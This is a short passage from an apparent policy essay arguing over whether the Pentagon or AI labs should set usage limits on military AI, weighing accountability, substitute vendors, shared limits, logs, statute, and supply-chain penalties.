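### Who should set the limits

Hegseth objects to vendors setting any of these limits. In January he asked for models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS. The best argument for his objection is accountability, since nobody elected the heads of the labs.

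Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) contains the usual reply that sellers routinely restrict how customers use their technology, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can find another seller. Anthropic's refusal did not decide what the military could do, because OpenAI announced a deal within hours.

The reply depends on the buyer being able to turn to another lab. If every lab imposed the same limits, the labs together would be making policy, so Hegseth's objection is stronger against shared limits than against one company's clause. The objection is weak against logs, which leave every decision with the Department, and it has no force against a statute, since Congress is elected too.

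A lab also has to be able to decline a term without being penalized. As long as refusing can lead to a supply-chain label, the lab cannot rely on its right to decline when it negotiates any of the clauses above.
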